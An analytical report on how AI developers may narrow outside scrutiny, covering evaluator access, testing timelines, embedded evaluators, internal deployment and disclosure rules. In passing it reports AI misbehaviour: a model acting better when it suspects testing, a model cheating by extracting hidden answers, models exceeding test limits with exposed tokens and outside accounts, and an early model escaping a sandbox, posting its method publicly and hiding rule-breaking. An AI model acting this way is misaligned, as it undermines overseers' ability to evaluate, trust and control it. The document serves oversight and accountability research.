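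Facebook also had a believable reason for its earlier restrictions, which was privacy. In April 2018, just after the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on tens of millions of users, Facebook sharply limited outside access to its data. Many academics who had broken no rules lost their research tools. They had good grounds to complain, but Facebook would have faced justified criticism if it had changed nothing.

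### The companies nobody remembers

Stories like Reddit's are much less famous than Theranos's, which distorts any lesson drawn from famous cases. Suppose 100 technology companies reduce outsiders' access and 15 of them are hiding something serious. Five of the 15 are eventually exposed, and the other ten look just like the innocent companies. Someone who studied only the five scandals might conclude that companies that reduce access are nearly always hiding something serious, when only 15 percent of them are.

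Famous scandals, like the surveys of caught fraudsters, may make some signs look more common than they are. Theranos threatened former employees, and they became witnesses against it. A company that treated its critics politely and paid departing staff well might have kept the same secret for longer.

Portland's investigators asked 60 other agencies about Greyball, and only 17 replied. Seven of those suspected that a ride company had used such software against them, and four said they had evidence. Only seven of the 17 collected any data from the companies, so some of the agencies that suspected nothing may have had no way to detect it.

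### What the guilty companies had in common

The four companies with a proven secret all gave their checkers something that looked like cooperation. Theranos gave an inspector a tour, Volkswagen offered explanations and a recall, Uber let officers book cars that never came, and Cruise held a call and filed a report. Reddit and Twitter cut people off openly. Checkers know when they have lost access, but if the access they get is misleading, they may reassure everyone else. The pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it suggests that outsiders should worry more about access that omits the important part than about an open refusal.

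The clearest similarity among the four cases is that the companies gave misleading answers. Each time, outsiders or officials asked about something that people inside the company already knew, and received an answer that was false or left out the main fact. Honest companies also make mistakes in their first replies, especially on the morning after an accident, but they can correct them once they know better. Volkswagen did not correct its answer for more than a year.

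Pressure on critics is a weaker sign of hidden wrongdoing than people often assume. Theranos put severe pressure on its critics while hiding a fraud. But Facebook also threatened AlgorithmWatch, a research group that studied its platforms, in 2021, and X sued critics, and no one found a comparable secret at either company. A company may go after critics because they are about to uncover a fraud, or because its managers are thin-skinned.

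The most useful lesson from these cases is to compare what a company supplies to its checkers with what everyone else receives. West Virginia's researchers compared cars in the laboratory with cars on the road, Portland compared rides ordered through the app with cars at the airport, and Bekavac and Palmieri compared Meta's research tool with what Instagram recommended to users. An AI evaluator could run its tests on both the version a developer supplied and the version customers use, then ask the developer to explain any large difference. This is impossible for a model that the developer never releases.

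## How have AI developers narrowed the access of outside testers?

An AI developer that wants less scrutiny can keep inviting outside testers but give them a weaker version of the model, less information about it or less time. The public record has many examples of limited access but few clear cases of a developer reducing access it had already given. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access considerably.

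### What a tester needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Outside testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine all of its internal workings, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and can train it further to find out what it can do.

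A developer can weaken even black-box access without ending it. If it leaves the safeguards on, testers learn how often the model refuses a dangerous request but not whether it could have carried the request out. If it limits the number of queries, testers can't run enough trials. If a model fails a hacking task in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a criminal could try more than 30 times. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit falls to 1 percent.

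Outside testers can use information such as the training data, the company's own test results, and how its safeguards work. Without it, they may repeat tests the company has already run and miss weaknesses the company already knows about. If a company stops sharing its internal results, readers of the testers' reports are unlikely to notice, because the testers still have a model to test and still publish.

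Developers give outside testers anywhere from no time before a model's release to more than 20 business days. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and rerun them. A developer can also reduce the useful time without changing the dates, by delivering a near-final version of the model late.

How much access testers need depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in abilities might call for white-box access and comprehensive information. More access creates risks and extra work for the developer, since testers could use next-word probabilities to infer the model's size and design, and someone has to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries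 already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

### Models that notice the test

Some recent models recognise tests and behave better during them, so access that was adequate for an older model may not be enough for a new one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove speculation about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. A tester who could only question the model would have seen the lower rate.

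Apollo therefore asks developers to give outside testers an equivalent of any technique their own staff used, unless they can show that the outsiders don't need it. As an evaluator, Apollo benefits from wider access, but the request is reasonable. Whether a developer has met it is also easy to check when the developer publishes its methods. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two of its models and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase.

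Testers can have fairly good access and still be unable to measure what a model can do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw written reasoning. It wanted to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But the model cheated unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success.

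METR didn't consider either number robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR only partly verified it, because OpenAI selected some of the evidence.

### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers for safety tests from several months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

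In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the published test periods and then spot-checked the results. The clearest comparisons are between test periods involving the same evaluator and developer.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
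| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

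The newspaper's account fits the older models. Outside testers started on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, whereas METR had six days with o1-preview that September. But METR's time with OpenAI's models then grew, so the reported cut was not the start of a steady decline. METR had about two weeks with o3, one of the models OpenAI was preparing to release when the story appeared, though other testers may have had less. The most recent figure for OpenAI is the eight days that the nonprofit SecureBio had for biology tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Because SecureBio is a different evaluator, this figure is only weak evidence about the trend.

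Nearly all these periods are short by the standard of the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Only the period for GPT-5 came close, because METR received the model four weeks before release.

Anthropic's reduction is the clearest in the table. The institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 included about six working days, so its time roughly halved with the next model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A faster schedule could explain the cut, and one short test is weak evidence of concealment.

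Access that is too brief for testers to reach a conclusion can leave the public with less evidence. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card, which counts in its favour, since a company that only wanted to look well tested could have left Apollo out.

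### Accidents during outside tests

A developer can have a good reason to restrict testers. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond their limits during outside tests of their hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute had switched off the filters against hacking and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside services. The institute found 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's model. It noticed the activity three days into the evaluation and contained it within about an hour.

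In the other incident, a model broke into a real website during a test run by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had meant to isolate the test but connected it to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain.

In response, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and when testers should stop. It didn't announce new restrictions. Evaluators also have to defend against ordinary attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and that attackers probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

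These incidents justify stricter isolation for hacking tests, especially when the safeguards are off, but they would be a poor reason to shorten a biology test or withhold internal results. Moving every test in-house wouldn't remove the danger either, because OpenAI's own agents caused the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI tightens its rules, it would be useful to check whether it also applies them to its own hacking tests.

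### Leaving without a trace

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

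METR had more freedom than in earlier work, because no company had the right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could publish. Companies could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently before approving any of its information for the public report.

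A silent exit hides more than a redaction. Under these terms, a company could read METR's private report on its agents and then leave. Suppose METR invites ten companies, five decline, and one joins but leaves after reading a damaging report. The public sees four participants, the same number it would see if all six had declined at the start because they were busy. As in the economic models of missing evidence, outsiders can't tell the company with bad news from those with no news to report. The published findings would also cover only the companies that stayed, which could make the industry look safer than it is.

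Readers can't know whether any company left METR's pilot, and the participation of four companies is no evidence that a fifth joined and left. There was a reasonable case for offering companies a way out. METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with them, and some might have refused to join an untested process without that option. Because of those relationships, METR also left out of its report some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It published all of these terms and acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

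### Who decides what testers publish

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication. The same condition applied to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November, as METR disclosed at the time. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the Sol account only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A right to block conclusions can matter even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator may avoid conclusions that would start a dispute.

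In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to rivals.

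One proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is easy to defend, although it could burden an industry with few qualified people. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This could also protect secrets, but it might discourage staff from speaking frankly and show managers which problems the evaluators were pursuing.

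Another source told Reuters that information a company considers a crucial secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. An honest company and a dishonest one could therefore ask for the same redaction. The terms the companies eventually agreed to are better evidence of their intentions than their requests for control during negotiations, which aren't a withdrawal.

### Testers inside the companies

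Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that it can't veto METR's conclusions. This was an improvement on an arrangement in which the company had to approve the whole report.

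OpenAI moved more slowly. On 12 September Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company announced that outsiders would test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Those omissions were not enough to conclude that OpenAI was backing out. In November it announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The four groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay would matter most if it kept a finding from the public until after the model's release.

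Not every embedded evaluator is equally independent. Constantin reported that Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, which it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but a favourable report from it would still be weaker evidence than one from METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

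### What deeper access has produced

METR published two judgements of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in quick succession, based on very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They didn't draw on the access of METR's staff, who had moved into Anthropic before the review appeared.

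The evaluators' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to a single internal document was therefore enough to change their view. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

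METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, is the better test of deep access. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this subject. This time METR also received extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

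METR could also compare Anthropic's private account with its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The central estimate in the private report was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was more reassuring than the private one, though not false, and readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both.

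| METR's work | What METR saw | The company's power over publication | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | The model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the whole account | No change to conclusions |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, and information about their use and monitoring | Redaction and silent exit | Some supporting details removed |
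| Anthropic misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Anthropic research assessment, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto, but it redacted most of the key evidence when METR had much deeper access. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a developer has little to redact if the evaluator saw little. A better measure is whether the evaluator could publish its conclusion and identify what was missing, as METR could.

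The missing evidence still matters because METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this problem is general. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, so without the evidence the public has to trust an opaque judgement.

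A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. On 4 December the company repeated its commercial reasons and refused to provide the unredacted assessment or the omitted information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee had never had such access, so the refusal was not a withdrawal. But White didn't offer to let members or their advisers read the material in confidence, which might have met both sides' concerns.

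### Signs an outsider can observe

Most of the useful signs come from comparing an evaluator's terms with those it had before, or with what the developer's own staff used:

- The same evaluator gets fewer working days with a new model that is at least as capable as the last one.
- Evaluators no longer receive the raw reasoning or a version without safeguards, or they lack a technique that the developer's own staff used on the same model.
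- An evaluator announces that it couldn't reach a conclusion, especially if more time or access would have solved the problem.
- A company regains the right to approve an evaluator's report, or the evaluator stops describing its terms.
- A company that took part in METR's pilot is absent from the next round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.
- Months after promising access, a developer still hasn't named an evaluator or published any terms.

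An evaluator's absence from a developer's latest release is harder to interpret. METR's list of its model evaluations shows none in partnership with Anthropic between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. During those 17-plus months, METR's work with Anthropic took other forms, as it reviewed the company's risk reports and included the company in its pilot. Someone who saw only the list could mistake the gap for a withdrawal. An outsider who notices such a gap should look for other work by the same evaluator, then ask the evaluator about the gap and note whether a confidentiality agreement prevents an answer.

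## When is keeping a model inside the company a warning sign?

Outside testers may never see a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. But every frontier model spends some time inside the company first, so an internal phase is not a warning sign by itself. It is more worrying if it lasts unusually long or if the company comes to rely on the model, and most worrying if the company reports nothing about it.

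### What a release sets off

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) count a model as internally deployed only once it is doing useful work inside the company, which excludes models still in training.

When a company releases a model, users report its faults, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. The developer usually publishes a system card too. None of this happens with an internal model, so outsiders learn about it only if the company or an employee tells them.

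The internal version may also differ from the one customers eventually get. According to Kwon and Casper, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may let an internal model change their code or start training runs. A good public record is therefore weak evidence of how the internal version behaves.

A public release can still leave an ability hidden from outsiders. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and a safeguarded version of it, Fable 5. Anthropic reported that when Fable's filters detect a hacking task, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Fable's users couldn't have discovered Mythos 5's hacking skills themselves and had to rely on Anthropic's published results.

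### Why every model spends time inside

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. The companies used this time to test and improve the models, which is what outsiders should want. Companies also keep many models that the public never hears about. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Many of these were presumably experiments or intermediate versions, so the number alone is not a warning sign.

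A company also has a commercial reason to hold a model back. If the model makes its researchers faster, selling access would help its rivals catch up. A company with this motive can be as silent as one that is hiding a danger. Honest and dishonest developers all keep models internal for a time, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the fact that a company is doing so (the likelihood ratio is about 1) and need to look at the details.

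As with testing time, the length of the internal phase is most informative when compared with that of the same developer's earlier models. An unusually long delay might still mean only that the model is unreliable.

The excuse that a model isn't ready for release is weaker if the whole company is using it. Twenty safety researchers might spend six months testing a model because it isn't ready. But if thousands of employees rely on it to write code and run experiments, the company evidently thinks it is ready for important work.

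Saying nothing about a model is harder to excuse than not releasing it, because a company can describe a model without giving anyone access. Fear of misuse may be a good reason to deny outsiders access, but it seldom justifies hiding the model's existence or how the company supervises it.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version became available to staff on 24 February. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

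Anthropic had previously let staff use new versions as soon as they passed the tests it ran during training. For the first time, it held this model back for a 24-hour review, because training had shown such a large jump in ability. A team ran about a dozen sets of checks, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team found no sign that the model was pursuing consistent aims of its own, so Anthropic let staff use it.

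The worst behaviour appeared afterwards. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, and in rare cases tried to hide rule-breaking. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

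Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. The review had missed the most worrying behaviour because it was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which were hard to imitate in automated tests. The small group of testers also couldn't try the model in as many situations as the whole staff later did.

Employees therefore found faults that the tests had missed, as customers do after a public release. But customers can complain in public, whereas Anthropic decided what the public would learn from its employees' experience. It chose to publish a system card of more than 240 pages, even though it wasn't putting the model on general sale. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, for testing. A company trying to hide a model's faults would be unlikely to report that the model had hidden evidence of its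 own actions, so this internal phase is poor evidence of concealment.

Some critics thought the report came too late. Anthropic's safety framework required it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that 42 days passed between the start of internal use and the report. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the framework set no deadline for making it. If Anthropic made it after 8 March, or never decided that the risk was "significant", it complied with the rule.

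The post's second complaint, which its author considers stronger, is that the framework also required a discussion whenever Anthropic "publicly" deployed a much more capable model, and some partner companies had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means ordinary people can use the model, which they couldn't. That seems the better reading, although Anthropic itself cited the rule when it announced a release limited to partners.

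Neither complaint proves that Anthropic broke its promise, but the 30-day rule has a weakness, because outsiders can't check a deadline that starts when the company decides.

### When the government holds a model back

In June 2026 the US government, rather than the developers, limited access to three new models. Early that month, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the limits that followed.

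Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, was still unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said that at the government's request it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name the customers, of whom there were about 20.

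These restrictions shouldn't count against either developer. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected to offer Sol more widely within weeks. Anthropic said it was working to make Fable available again. If the authorities seized a client's records, an auditor would still care about the missing evidence but wouldn't blame the client for it.

Outsiders still lost the chance to test the models, and some doubted the reason was good. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that officials were choosing who got access without any law or process.

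A developer might privately welcome such an order, so its choices on matters the order doesn't cover are worth watching. OpenAI still let METR evaluate Sol that month. A developer that used a government restriction on sales as an excuse to turn away evaluators the restriction didn't cover would itself be withdrawing from outside scrutiny.

### Protection or concealment

The best reason to hold a model back is that criminals could use it. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic released it first to organisations that maintain important software, which gave them time to repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. The company also judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious groups.

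*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written about four months after Mythos Preview entered internal use, says that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it mainly warns about companies using their best internal models to build the next ones. If an internal model has harmful aims, it might pass them on to its successor. A safety check just before the successor's release could then come too late, because the successor might be able to deceive the testers or the company might be unwilling to give it up.

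A long delay also leaves everyone else with an outdated idea of what AI can do. Officials may write rules for last year's models, and safety researchers outside the company can't study the new one. Meanwhile, only a few people can use a powerful tool. The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. It says releasing Mythos Preview soon after training would have been better, on the grounds that the model didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

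The strongest argument against release in the post is that rivals could use a released model to speed up their research, or train their own models on its answers. This would shorten the time everyone has to prepare for more dangerous systems. The author thinks the benefits of release are probably greater, but is far from certain.

A short delay in releasing a model that can break into widely used software seems easy to defend, since repairs take time. The case weakens as the months pass, especially if rivals release models with similar skills. Keeping the model's existence secret was always harder to justify than restricting access to it. Anthropic, for example, described Mythos Preview's capabilities in a public system card without releasing the model to the public.

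A company can use a model it considers too dangerous to sell without being hypocritical, because employees are easier to identify and supervise than anonymous customers. But if it cites danger as its reason for not selling the model, it should also take more care when using it internally. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a modest example of such care. A company that warned the public about its model would be harder to believe if it gave that model unrestricted access to its own computers.

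### What the law requires companies to report

Kwon and Casper examined how American and European rules treat internal use, and found three gaps:

- The rules don't clearly state which internal uses they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results.
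- Companies can change internal models continuously, while the rules mostly rely on reports at fixed times or after a "material" change. A company might retrain a model every day in February and give it new tools every week. If it considers each change too small to matter, it need not report before the next deadline.
- Regulators can't easily find out which internal models exist. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

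The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the EU Code applies to developers that sign it.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risks from internal use | Published framework | Published framework | Framework covering the model's whole life |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | No fixed interval; the developer updates its model report after material changes |
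| Detailed report on a model | Public, when the developer offers it to others | Public, when the developer offers it to others | To the regulator, when the developer places it on the market |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Help in discovering unreported use | Whistleblower protection | Registration of developers, renewed every two years | Regulators can request further documents |

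Experts differ over how much the European rules require. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues read all three sets of rules as requiring risk reports on internal use. Kwon and Casper think European regulators may see only a high-level framework for a model that never leaves the company, because the detailed report is due when the model goes on the market. But they note that the EU's AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use, which may include the developer's own use. If regulators count the developer's own use, most important internal models would need a detailed report.

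The American summaries are confidential, so a developer that tells the public nothing about an internal model may have told California a lot. Outsiders should ask whether the developer has filed its summaries before assuming that nobody outside the company knows about the model. Even if it has, the state receives a summary without the test data behind it, and neither state law provides a way to verify what the company writes.

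### A company with nothing on sale

Safe Superintelligence shows how little a developer may have to disclose if it releases nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024. It has raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the company published no research in its first two years and that, for much of that time, its website held only a short mission statement and a recruitment page. In late August 2026 an investor said the company would launch its first model within days, and a few outsiders were rumoured to be trying it already.

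Those two years of silence weren't a withdrawal by the definition used here, because the company broke no earlier practice. It had said from the start that it would pursue a single product without a stream of releases. It may also have had no powerful model for much of that time, and therefore nothing alarming to report, but outsiders couldn't tell whether that was the case.

California and New York require quarterly summaries only from "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to 机器之心, Safe Superintelligence had no revenue when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A company could therefore build a very capable model, use it only for its own research, and not have to file the summaries because it had sold nothing. A threshold based on spending or computing power would cover such a company.

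### What developers say they do first

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers what they do before giving staff broad access to a new model. Its survey covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

The developers' practices differed widely. One said outside evaluators had finished their safety tests before broad internal use, and another said they had finished afterwards. A third had completed only some of the outside tests beforehand, those for hacking, scheming and whether a model understands its own situation. One developer said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another claimed to put as much effort into managing risk as it would for a public release.

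OpenAI said that under its safety framework, models at or approaching "Critical", the highest capability level, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release them. It said it had no such models at the time. The commitment therefore applied only to future models and did not cover how much testing OpenAI required before staff used its existing ones.

The developers' answers are unverified, but they give outsiders a baseline. Discovering that a developer tested afterwards, when it had said it tested first, would be a much clearer warning sign than a low standard it had admitted to. The developer with no formal requirements may have been running larger risks, but its answer was at least candid.

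### Making a long internal phase checkable

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of disclosures. The disclosures would also cover models sold to the public if staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining core systems. Otherwise, a company could avoid disclosure by selling a limited version of the same model.

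The right-hand column below suggests how an evaluator or regulator with access could check each kind of disclosure.

| Category | Examples from the list | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of research and coding skill; how far internal models are ahead of public ones | Run the same tests on the internal model |
| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Examine a random sample of logs and code reviews |
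| Safety measures | How the company monitors the model; whether staff have tried to defeat the monitoring | Let an outsider try to defeat it |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Compare the policy with access records and incident files |

Outside checks can work. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's pilot with four companies also showed that developers can let an outsider examine their best internal models.

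Charnock and colleagues recognise that the full list would be a burden, so they pick out four items to start with: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process human experts review. The gap between internal and public models is the most useful of these for detecting concealment, and a company could describe it in general terms without revealing how it built its models.

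They suggest a short public report, with sensitive details going only to regulators or trusted evaluators. A new report would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changed significantly. The second condition is essential because Mythos Preview's whole six-week internal phase could have fitted between two quarterly reports, even though its arrival was plainly a significant change. The weakness is that the company would again decide what counts as significant, as it did under Anthropic's 30-day rule.

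Charnock and colleagues think developers would have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic for models that never leave the company, since misleading statements might not be discovered. The record would be a stronger deterrent if evaluators sometimes checked it at short notice.

The list also leaves out how long each model has been in internal use, which Charnock and colleagues considered asking but gave a lower priority. It should be a high priority for anyone watching for withdrawal, because it takes almost no effort to report and reveals little to rivals. A company could give a regulator the date on which each major model became available to staff. The deadline for the first report could be counted from that date, so the company would have no say in when the period began.

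## What can be read from missing documents, rewritten promises and restrained critics?

People who can't test a model depend on what its developer publishes and what the developer's staff are free to say. A company can restrict both without ending any evaluator's access. Researchers can count what disappears from documents because these have dates and earlier versions, but they have no way to count what former employees would have said if they had been free to speak.

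### Are developers publishing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions include whether a company reveals how much computing power it used to train its main model, and whether it published risk tests when it released the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. That edition is still the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cited the fall as evidence that AI companies had become less transparent.

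Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers wrote 55 new questions for 2025, adapted another 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some questions harder. A company could once earn a point by vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

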